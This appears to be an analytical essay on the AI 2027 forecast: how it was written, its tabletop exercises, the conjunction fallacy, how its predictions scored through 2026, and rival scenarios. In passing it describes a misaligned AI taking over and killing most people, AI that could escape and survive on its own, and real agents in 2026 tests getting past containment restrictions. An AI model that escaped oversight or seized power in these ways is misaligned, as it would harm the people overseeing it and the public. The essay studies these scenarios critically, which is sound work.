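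The reply is less convincing for the December 2025 change, which came mostly from correcting the model. The bug, the cost estimate and the treatment of diminishing returns had all made the original date too early, which is a reason to worry that the forecasters were less careful when checking results they expected. The return to 2027 depends mainly on evidence from Anthropic that didn't exist in April 2025, so it doesn't vindicate the original calculation.

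Kokotajlo also broke the rule that the reply relies on, which is that a forecaster who can predict the direction of his next revision should already have made part of it. In December he wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected to move his date earlier once he knew more.

Forecast dates sometimes move for reasons unrelated to evidence about AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented under *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) that his views lay between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at his own numbers more closely, he corrected this to say he was close to Lifland on both the automated coder and AI that outperforms top experts. He added that his views weren't very stable on reflection. A shift of a few months in one person's median may reflect only this kind of rechecking or instability.

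Forecasts are more useful when forecasters say beforehand what would change their minds. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled that very fast progress might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was just over two hours, and he concluded that progress had been faster than the historical rate but without any very large jump. In December, Kokotajlo wrote that he would count at least fourfold growth in AI revenue in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and twofold growth or less as evidence for longer ones. He also wanted a reliable series of coding-uplift measurements more than any other trend, but he still doesn't have one because developers have become unwilling to work without AI for an experiment.

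## Turning the estimates into a story

Kokotajlo and his colleagues began drafting AI 2027 in early 2024, more than a year before they published it. They did most of the modelling behind its dates after they started drafting, which affects how much support the models give the story.

### Drafting and starting again

Lifland wrote most of the first draft, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around mid-2024, and the work took about nine more months. On AXRP, Lifland credited Kokotajlo with the overall vision and much of the high-level plot. Romeo Dean worked part-time, mainly on compute and security.

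Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present and wrote the first period, up to mid-2025. Then they asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending, without aiming for any particular one. They threw that draft away and began again, repeating the process many times before they had a version they found plausible.

Working forwards makes each period follow from the one before. In the published story, OpenBrain's leaders are reluctant to shut down a suspicious AI in October 2027 partly because China stole an earlier model in February. Starting again also lets writers correct the early chapters once they have thought through the later ones. But they risk adjusting the early chapters to suit an ending they have grown used to, even if they never set out to reach it.

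More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts on AI policy and dozens on technical work. The AI Futures Project thanks Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited computer scientist in the world, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about large language models. The list is good evidence that the group looked for criticism, but people can comment on a draft without agreeing with it.

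The group wrote the hopeful ending after finishing the one in which AI takes over. In *Footnotes*, the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the hopeful ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. They wanted to show which decisions separated the two outcomes. Lifland also recalls worrying that a single ending would make the group look more certain than it was.

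Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last one, to make them more engaging. He spent much less time on the project than the others, but Lifland thought he was probably a very large part of its success.

### What tabletop exercises can and can't show

In a tabletop exercise, people simulate a scenario by playing the roles of companies, governments and AI systems. The AI Futures Project's version takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. The story starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen its weights. Players have included researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

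Kokotajlo and colleagues say that about 25 exercises informed the scenario. The group's other counts range from more than a dozen to over 30, perhaps because it kept running them. The main benefit of the exercises is that somebody is responsible for each side. A writer working alone can easily make China do whatever the plot needs, but a person playing China wants to win and has hours to think about how. Kokotajlo and colleagues found that the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing AI strategy.

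The exercises also show that the same beginning can lead to many different stories. Every game includes cyberattacks. Sometimes China invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a third world war. Sometimes the governments hardly react and leave the leading company in charge. The AI is misaligned in some games but not in others. The published scenario has only two endings, and neither includes a world war.

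These results are not evidence about whether AI will automate coding in 2027, because every game starts after that has happened. The AI Futures Project chose April 2027 as the starting point because it was the last point in the story that felt anywhere close to a robust prediction. The exercises therefore cover the part of the story in which the group had the least confidence.

The games are also a poor way to estimate probabilities. If 5 games out of 25 ended in war, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 9% to 39%, and that rate would apply only to the game with these players. Journalists and researchers may take risks that a president wouldn't, and the person running the game has to decide on the spot whether an inventive move works. Nobody can play a superintelligence realistically. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare guessing its strategy to predicting the moves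 of a much better chess player.

RAND, an American research institute, runs similar exercises for a more modest purpose. It has run 52 of them, using nine crises, for more than 1,400 player-hours in total. Girven, describing this work for RAND, gives the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that the players face an acute national crisis while someone acting as the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. An official who discovers during such a game that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre has learned something useful, even if that crisis never happens. A forecaster also needs to know how likely the crisis is.

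### Too few surprises

As Lifland's example of the quiet months showed, writers who always choose the likeliest next step never include a surprise.

The problem gets worse when there are several kinds of surprise. Suppose a war, a financial crash, a major cyberattack, a political scandal and a scientific breakthrough each have a 3% chance of happening in any month, independently. The chance that none of them happens in two years is 0.97<sup>120</sup>, or less than 3%. A story without any shocks is still more likely than any other equally detailed story, but it's a very bad guide to those two years.

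Writers could instead draw events at random according to their probabilities. In this example, two years would contain 3.6 shocks on average, with their type and timing left to chance. Lifland thought the group should perhaps have sampled more surprises this way, but he also saw that any particular shock would give critics an improbable event to complain about. A random draw would also produce a different story each time, so the group would have needed to publish several to show the range. The tabletop exercises showed the writers some of that range, but readers of AI 2027 see little of it.

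### Which came first, the date or the models

AI 2027 has five research supplements, and the group used them in different ways.

| Supplement | When the group worked on it | What it did for the story |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | From early 2024 | Supplied numbers that went straight into the story |
| AI goals | Before settling what the AI wants | Listed possible goals, from which the group chose the one it thought most likely |
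| Security | Alongside the drafting | Supported the theft of the weights and helped with details |
| Takeoff | Mostly late | Helped to space the milestones |
| Timelines | Mostly late | Explained and checked a date that the group had already chosen |

The date was originally Kokotajlo's median. In 2024 he thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, that companies had done relatively little training on those, and that increasing that training by a few orders of magnitude might be enough. He also couldn't think of a benchmark that would take until after 2027 to reach its ceiling if its trend continued. A very rough early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps method influenced him too. The time-horizon-extension method can't have been the original source, because METR didn't publish its measurements until 2025.

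When later modelling and new evidence moved Kokotajlo's median to 2028, the group left the plot unchanged, partly because an extra year wouldn't have changed the story's implications. Lifland said that making takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would also have required extensive rewriting, whereas the compute figures were easy to adjust. The published story takes nine months to go from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, somewhat faster than the takeoff simulation's median of 13 months.

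In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that the supplements turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". That description is fair for compute and the AI's goals but too generous for the date. The timelines model was mainly a check, and a check only provides evidence if it could have failed. Kokotajlo has said that the group would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. But the people running the check already had a date in mind, chose most of the inputs by judgement and missed a bug that made the result too early.

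The model's agreement with the story therefore adds only a little support for 2027. For the same reason, titotal's criticism of the model weakens the story less than it would if the date had come from the model. Anyone arguing about the original date has to address Kokotajlo's reasoning about training AI on long tasks, which no simulation in the supplements tests directly.

### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

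A scenario can be very unlikely even if every estimate behind it is sound. The table multiplies the chances of independent steps to give the chance that all of them happen.

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

In *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, criticizes futurists for telling stories with unsupported details. He interrupts an imagined prediction of an arms race to ask how the futurist knows it will be China. Every added detail needs its own support, but a story can easily include details without it.

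Some of the details in AI 2027 have very little support. In the race ending, AI waits more than two years after becoming superintelligent before it kills nearly everyone. Lifland said the AI would delay for some time to be sure it could survive without people, but he didn't think the group had thought much about the exact timing. He also put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, even if it took over, at less than 50%, since keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. Many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. Yet readers who remember one thing about AI 2027 probably remember the killing.

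The steps in a scenario are rarely independent, though, so the whole can be much more likely than the simple product. Lifland gave the example of the two main estimates in AI 2027. If AI automates coding within a year, that suggests that reaching each new level of ability takes relatively little compute and algorithmic progress, so the rest of the way to superintelligence should be shorter too. If the first of ten steps has an 80% chance, and each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 50%. It would be 11% if the steps were independent and each had an 80% chance.

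The 11% is the chance that all ten steps happen, and it is unreasonable to demand that a forecaster get every step right. If the steps are independent and each has an 80% chance, the forecaster has a 68% chance of getting at least eight right. If each step either happens or doesn't, there are 1,024 possible stories, and the one in which all ten happen is the most likely, even at 11%. A low overall probability is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a scenario, though it does make it worth checking which steps the conclusion depends on.

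The group disagreed about whether to include superhumanly persuasive AI, and ended up weakly predicting that it was possible. Alexander thought leaving it out would change little, because the AI in the story had enough other ways to achieve its goals. If he is right, readers who doubt that AI could be so persuasive should consider that exact story less likely, but a takeover almost as likely as before.

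### Why detail makes a forecast more convincing

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, but it often makes it seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy and tested whether it affects forecasts. They asked some people to forecast an outcome and others to forecast the same outcome together with a possible cause. They tested 245 students at the University of British Columbia, then 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts.

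| Who answered | Outcome, for the year 1983 | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

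These figures are geometric means. In each case the second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Yet the professionals rated the combination of an invasion and a diplomatic break more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break.

Other experiments in the same paper suggest that the causal link accounts for much of the error. Of 115 students, 58% thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with the age of another, unrelated man, only 29% of a new group made the mistake.

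Motives have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank what the police might conclude. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the description of the killing added that he wanted to stop the employee from talking to the police. Adding a motive had the largest effect when the motive was plausible but not obvious, which is the kind a good storyteller tries to find.

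Part of the forecasters' result has an innocent explanation. Different people judged the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Those who read only about the diplomatic break may never have thought of Poland, and those who read about both may have realized that a break was more likely than they would have guessed. In that case, the longer story corrected an oversight. The two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth.

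That explanation doesn't cover the heart-attack question, where each student saw both options. Some critics thought people were misunderstanding the word "and". Tversky and Kahneman had also found fewer mistakes when they asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities. In 2001 Kahneman and one of the critics, Ralph Hertwig, tested clearer wordings together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mistakes persisted with one wording, and with the other they reappeared once the experimenters removed some unrelated items from the list. The fallacy therefore depends partly on how the question is asked, but misunderstanding "and" doesn't fully explain it. Those tests used descriptions of people, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

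Imagining an outcome can be enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that the people who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the other group did, though the exercise had given neither group any new information about the election.

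Reading several scenarios is an obvious remedy, but it can make too many of them seem likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described experiments in which people worked through stories about the futures of Canada and Japan. They raised their estimates for so many of the possible futures that the probabilities added up to more than 100%, although only one could happen. Flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this than people with one big theory, presumably because they found each new story easier to believe. Anyone who reads several AI scenarios should therefore check that their probabilities still add up to 100%.

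These experiments give reason to be wary of stories like AI 2027, in which events are linked by cause and effect and companies, governments and AI systems have understandable motives. Alexander's rewriting made the story more engaging but couldn't make the forecast more likely to be right. Lifland said one reason to write a scenario was that it feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument. This is a sensible way to draw attention to a neglected risk, but readers shouldn't count that feeling as evidence, because it comes from the form of the writing.

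Tversky and Kahneman also warned that stories make plans look too safe. A plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, which make a good story, but it can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. This affects the slowdown ending more than the race ending, because readers see OpenBrain's new safety plan work one step at a time and can easily overlook the many ways it could have failed.

### The case for writing the details anyway

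Tversky and Kahneman objected to using scenarios to estimate probabilities, but they accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. Kokotajlo and colleagues defend detail mostly on similar grounds. They argue that describing the whole picture makes them notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss. They think the project would have lost much of its value if they had written only that a superintelligence would find some way to win.

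Their best example is the good ending with a longer pause, which they couldn't make believable. It's easy to say in the abstract that the leading company should slow down until its AI is safe, but writing the story means deciding what China does in each month of the pause and who persuades it to wait. The group learned something from this failure even if no event in AI 2027 happens. But the failure is only weak evidence that a longer pause is impossible, since a few writers with the same assumptions may have missed a way to do it.

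Alexander gives another example. In the scenario, the best open-source models are a year or two behind the leading companies, as he thought they were in 2025. But the intelligence explosion also takes only a year or two, so when the leading companies' AI passes the human level, the open models are only somewhat better than the best AI of 2025. They can't do much to keep the coming superintelligence in check. People often argue about open-source AI without comparing these two lengths of time, and a story with dates makes the comparison hard to avoid. The conclusion wouldn't hold if the intelligence explosion took ten years.

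It's harder to tell whether Alexander changed his mind because of such arguments or because he had spent so long with the story. He didn't accept all of it. In the scenario, AI converts factories to building robots in about a year. Alexander compared this to Willow Run, a Ford factory that was making a bomber every hour three years after the US government first asked for it, but he still wasn't convinced that superintelligence could convert factories that quickly. Carroll's experiment gives some reason to discount opinions that people form by imagining a future in detail, but Alexander's doubts suggest that a reader can learn from a scenario and still reject parts of it.

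Detail is also supposed to attract precise disagreement, and AI 2027 had mixed success at this. It received more attention than Lifland had expected (around the 90th percentile of his expectations), and he was pleased that some people who disagreed with it still found it worth reading. But many readers argued about the year in the title, and the criticisms that led him to change the work were mostly about the timelines model, not the plot. Lifland was also disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios people wrote, despite the $2,500 prize. Kokotajlo thought one attempt fell short mainly because it ended too early. It explained why a chip shortage would prevent AGI in 2027, which would have been enough for a critique, but not what would happen in 2028 or 2029.

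The last part of the defence is that a scenario can be useful without coming true in detail. The 68% chance of getting at least eight steps out of ten supports this, but allowing for wrong steps also makes a scenario harder to prove wrong. If China never steals the weights, for example, the group could call the theft an illustrative detail, while a critic could reply that the race in late 2027 depends on it. Both would have a point, because the notes to AI 2027 give reasons for many of its details but don't rank them by how much the ending depends on each.

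## Checking a scenario against what happened

To score a scenario, a grader first has to split it into separate, dated claims. Some claims are numbers, such as a company's revenue at the end of 2025, which anyone can compare with the real figure. Others are descriptions, such as AI agents being impressive in demonstrations but unreliable at work, and the grader has to judge how well they fit what happened.

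The AI Futures Project scores the numerical predictions in AI 2027 by their pace of progress, which is how fast reality is moving compared with the story. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule. If AI reaches some level five months after publication in the story but takes eight months in reality, the pace is 5/8, or about 0.63. If AI hasn't reached that level yet, the grader can look up when AI was at its present level in the story. If AI has taken ten months to make the progress it made in six months in the story, the pace is 0.6.

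This is fairer than marking each claim right or wrong, since being a month late isn't the same as being three years late. It also lets forecasters revise the story simply by stretching the remaining timeline. But it assumes reality is following the same path at a different speed. Many of the most important events in AI 2027, such as the theft of Agent-2 or the committee's 6–4 vote, either happen or don't, so they have no pace to measure.

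### How the 2025 predictions did

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Averages over the categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about compute. The group preferred the lower figures because its main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of compute, and it can track those capabilities more directly.

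A made-up example shows how the two kinds of average can differ. Suppose the seven compute predictions are all on schedule, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, all have a pace of 0.5. The average over predictions is 0.73, and the average over the five categories is 0.6. The choice of average matters less if readers look at the categories separately.

| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened | Result |
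|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 (from 72%) | The best score was 74.5% | Well behind |
| The leading company has annualized revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025 | OpenAI had about $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October | Behind |
| Compute grows rapidly | It did, though probably no company trained a much larger model than GPT-4.5 | Mostly on pace |
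| 80% time horizons grow rapidly | They grew at 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace | Depends on the curve |
| AI speeds up AI research | By late 2025 it did so about as much as the group had thought it did in early 2025 | Behind |

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

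The two results for time horizons come from two versions of the forecast. Real horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph that the group originally shared, which contained an error. That comparison is the better test of what the group showed its readers. A better test of the model is to compare real horizons with a typical simulated run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and they grew at 1.04 times the pace of that run.

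The poor result for research speed-up is also hard to interpret. The group wrote AI 2027 before METR published the trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. The group later lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the scenario's starting level now looks too high. AI Futures Project thinks this arguably makes the grade too harsh, because AI's help did increase during 2025. But the starting level was part of the forecast, and the takeoff depends more on this measure than on any other.

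Most of the descriptions were more accurate. As AI 2027 had predicted, agents for everyday errands struggled to find users while coding agents spread quickly. But it clearly overstated the gap between companies. It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas AI Futures Project estimated the real lead among the top American companies at no more than two months. A smaller lead makes the slowdown ending harder to believe, since OpenBrain can pause in that ending partly because its American rivals are behind.

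Some of the successes were easy, such as the account of how companies train models to follow a written specification, which the group admits was already true when it published. Others depend on vague words. AI 2027 said companies would update their models "frequently", which a reader commenting on the grading had taken to mean every day or week, but the group counted more frequent releases as a match.

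AI 2027 also predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as Bing's chatbot threatening people in 2023. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in AI 2027 had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, but Grok's behaviour was only partly provoked, so the group left open whether the incident contradicted the prediction.

### Stretching the takeoff dates

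For this exercise, AI Futures Project treats the takeoff in AI 2027 as lasting all of 2027, from full coding automation to superintelligence. The takeoff therefore begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. Dividing both numbers by the pace gives the stretched dates.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
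| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |

These dates depend on the estimate of the pace, which soon changed. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to the grading that new data implied a pace of about 75%. In August Lifland and colleagues estimated it at 70% to 90%. The August figure isn't directly comparable with February's, because they had dropped the old predictions about late-2025 compute and mid-2025 benchmarks, and the benchmarks were one of the scenario's worst results.

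Even a precise estimate wouldn't justify assuming that the pace will stay constant. At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would last 18 months instead of 12. But its length depends largely on how quickly AI acquires research taste and how hard new improvements are to find, and a disappointing benchmark score in 2025 is weak evidence about either.

The pace could also change before takeoff starts. AI Futures Project expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, which moved its dates at a 65% pace from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. More help from AI with AI research would have the opposite effect.

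Kokotajlo uses the calculation as a rough check on his other methods. In August he noted that a pace of 75% would put the automated coder in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% would put it in early 2028. As a result, he moved his overall forecast one month earlier, which seems a reasonable amount of weight to give this method.

### The 2026 chapters

By early October 2026, AI Futures Project hadn't published a separate grading of the chapters about 2026. The closest is its August update, in which Lifland and colleagues called the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander also credits AI 2027 with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. Both verdicts come from people who wrote the scenario, but the growth of AI-written code at software companies supports them.

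The speed-up of research is harder to judge. In AI 2027, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In August, the actual speed-up was still much further behind the scenario than the other measures were. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo and Lifland said in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario if METR was right. Part of that change may be real, but it also reflects a new source of evidence, most of which outsiders can't check.

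The scenario was right that AI would become good at hacking as a by-product of learning to code. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. Anthropic's security team said this ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Whether Mythos, announced in April 2026, arrived early or late depends on which prediction it is compared with. AI 2027 describes Agent-1 as a good hacker in late 2025, which would make Mythos a few months late. In the scenario's January 2027, Agent-2 could hack into servers and survive on its own if it escaped. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), a project by someone unconnected with the scenario, compares Mythos with Agent-2 and says the prediction came true about a year early. FutureSearch thought Mythos hadn't reached Agent-2's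 level.

During 2026, AI agents in tests also got past restrictions meant to contain them. In the story, OpenBrain is by this time secure against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Lifland and colleagues thought Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't reached that level, because neither was yet secure against its own agents.

FutureSearch found the parallels between the scenario and real government involvement unnerving, but some are loose. In the scenario, the Defense Department quietly gives OpenBrain more work in early 2026. The real department signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, then declared the company a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 for refusing some of its terms. A judge blocked the designation, and OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic had refused.

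FutureSearch compares the government's blacklisting of Anthropic with a passage set in May 2027, in which OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathize with AI safety. Both the government and OpenBrain treat concern about safety as disloyalty, but a government blacklisting a whole company is a very different event. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, as the government does in the story, but its aim was to make Anthropic remove safeguards rather than to bring AI resources together.

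The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong. In it, China is merging its AI companies' work into a national effort, but Lifland and colleagues thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. The scenario was closer on the technology gap. In the scenario, Chinese models are about six months behind OpenBrain's, and one analysis based on the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a four-month gap. FutureSearch took China's smaller role so far as a reason to expect it to play a smaller part later, which would weaken the scenario's main argument against slowing down.

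Revenue is well ahead of the scenario. Todd compares the $38 billion a year that AI 2027 gives the largest company in September 2026 with Anthropic's actual figure of about $65 billion. AI 2027 has the largest company reaching $55 billion at the end of 2026, 21 months after publication. Anthropic passed that level within about 17 months, which is at least 1.2 times the scenario's pace.

Time horizons are likely to end 2026 far behind the simulated run that had looked so accurate in February. That run reaches an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of the year. Todd had forecast about six hours, and in October he thought that was on track. The run was easy to match at first because its growth becomes much steeper later. The gap is even larger on real research tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the original forecast overstates what AI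 can do inside companies by more than 100 times, though it acknowledges that the forecast used METR's scale and allowed for a gap.

*AI 2027 Tracker* attempts the most systematic outside scoring. In April 2026 it rated 53 claims.

| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups contain 27 claims, which is 51% of the total, 61% of the testable claims, and 87% of the testable claims not rated "emerging". The tracker's author sees a pattern in which risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. But the capability claims are mostly numerical, so they can fall measurably short, while many of the security and politics claims are descriptions that a roughly similar event can satisfy. That difference alone could produce much of the pattern.

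### How "What 2026 Looks Like" did

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario can be checked against more years of events. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded the scenario's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Overall, 19 of the 35 were correct (54%). The share fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the last. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, counts 48% of its 69 past predictions as fully correct. Those predictions covered only the year ahead, but they may have been harder to get right, since a story also contains many unremarkable claims.

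In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had predicted training runs costing over $100 million and expected companies to turn from making models bigger to letting them work longer before answering. He also described groups of cooperating AI systems, which he called "bureaucracies" and which are much like today's agent frameworks. He predicted an American fight to restrict China's access to chips, but he expected it in 2024 and it happened in 2022. Kokotajlo said he had worked out the obvious next step at each stage and been rather lucky with the years.

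He was wrong about several things outside the software. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but new factories ran late and the shortage got worse. He thought companies would train agents partly on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in coding, mathematics and web research. He also hadn't considered how expensive it would be for an AI to process the images in a video game, or how little companies would earn from it.

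Kokotajlo's largest miss was AI propaganda. In the story, it grows enormously and helps split Americans into separate political internets by 2026. He accepted that he was probably wrong, but added that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realizing. This is possible, since the people running fake accounts don't publish their results, but it makes the prediction very hard to score.

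### How much a good score should count for

Lifland and colleagues graded their own scenario, AI 2027. They chose the measures, estimated some of the results themselves and decided which predictions to drop. They made their spreadsheet public, and in February they based their headline figure on the category averages instead of the higher averages over single predictions, which counts in their favour. But graders can always find reasons to doubt a measure that goes against them. The biggest error in the August grading was a prediction that the public would care more about AI. A survey showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure.

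The outside assessments aren't fully independent either. Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, but he relies on the group's own figure of 70% to 90%. *AI 2027 Tracker* checks its ratings partly against the group's grading. FutureSearch helped write the original timelines forecast, though it was the most cautious contributor and so had less reason to exaggerate the story's success. It moved its own date for the superhuman coder up by only a year, to 2031, and warned that it couldn't measure how many of the story's details were right.

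Luck and selection can also make a scenario look more impressive than it is. People still discuss "What 2026 Looks Like" because it did well. If 200 people had each written a scenario with a 1% chance of doing so well by luck, the chance of at least one such success would be 87%. With ten people, it would be about 10%. Kokotajlo says that complete stories of this kind are rare, so the 10% figure is probably closer for 2021. Many people make bolder short forecasts, though, and most of the failures are soon forgotten. *2025 in AI predictions* records one programmer's offer to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025.

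AI 2027 is a better test, because it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out. But most of what it has gotten right so far is also compatible with many slower forecasts. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance, and thinks coding agents were 90% likely to spread in 2026 if a fast takeoff was coming and 60% likely otherwise. Seeing them spread should raise the 20% only to 27%. A reliable measurement of research speed-up that was 50% likely if a fast takeoff was coming and 5% likely otherwise would raise the 20% to 71%.

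Kokotajlo similarly told Collier that AI 2027 covers fewer years than his first scenario but more technological change, including AI that keeps learning after training, entirely new designs and the intelligence explosion. His record from 2021 to 2026, which covers the step from text predictors to chatbots and agents, is good evidence that he understands how one AI product leads to the next, but much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does the research. In February the group guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

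## Rival scenarios and the assumptions that separate them

People who expected slower change would also have predicted most of what AI 2027 has gotten right so far, so we can't tell from its record which future is coming. Its main rivals each differ from it in a different way. In one, AI may improve quickly, but the economy takes decades to absorb it. In another, people lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Policy researchers have also written sets of scenarios, and in some, AI progress slows before 2030.

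### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known alternative to AI 2027 and appeared twelve days after it. Kapoor later worked on the test in which AI agents wrote poor research papers. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed most of life over several decades. They present this as the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it.

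They argue that many steps separate a new AI capability from its effects on society. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide these steps into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the last details of real use |
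| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and worries about safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic statistics | Reorganizing companies, and changing laws and customs |

Each stage has its own pace because different people do the work and different things hold them up. Even with a better model, a manager still has to learn how to reorganize a department. If, to use made-up figures, invention takes 2 years, a reliable product 3, early adoption 5 and adaptation 20, the whole process takes 30 years. If AI made invention instantaneous, it would still take 28. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to an economy instead of a research team. The usual historical example is factories, whose owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

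Benchmark scores measure progress in the first stage, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect them to carry over to the others. AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Average scores also hide unreliability. An assistant that books the right flight 95 times out of 100 would score very well, but its user would still have to check every booking. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan instead expects radiology jobs to grow for decades, although nobody has identified an ability that explains why. Radiology is only one famous case, and Narayanan accepts that the internet destroyed some professions.

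Narayanan also separates how many people use AI from how much they use it. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He converts this into a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points by assuming that AI saves a quarter of the time in the hours when people use it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

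A September 2025 guide on the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives other examples. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Most American doctors used AI in some way, but the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are good evidence that access can spread much faster than use. They are weaker evidence about today's agents, which do more of the work themselves and so require less effort from the user.

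### Can an AI company skip the slow stages?

The intelligence explosion in AI 2027 happens mostly inside one company. OpenBrain invents a method, turns it into a tool and reorganizes its research around it, all without waiting for a customer or a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about slow adoption in hospitals and law firms for several years while OpenBrain was building superintelligence.

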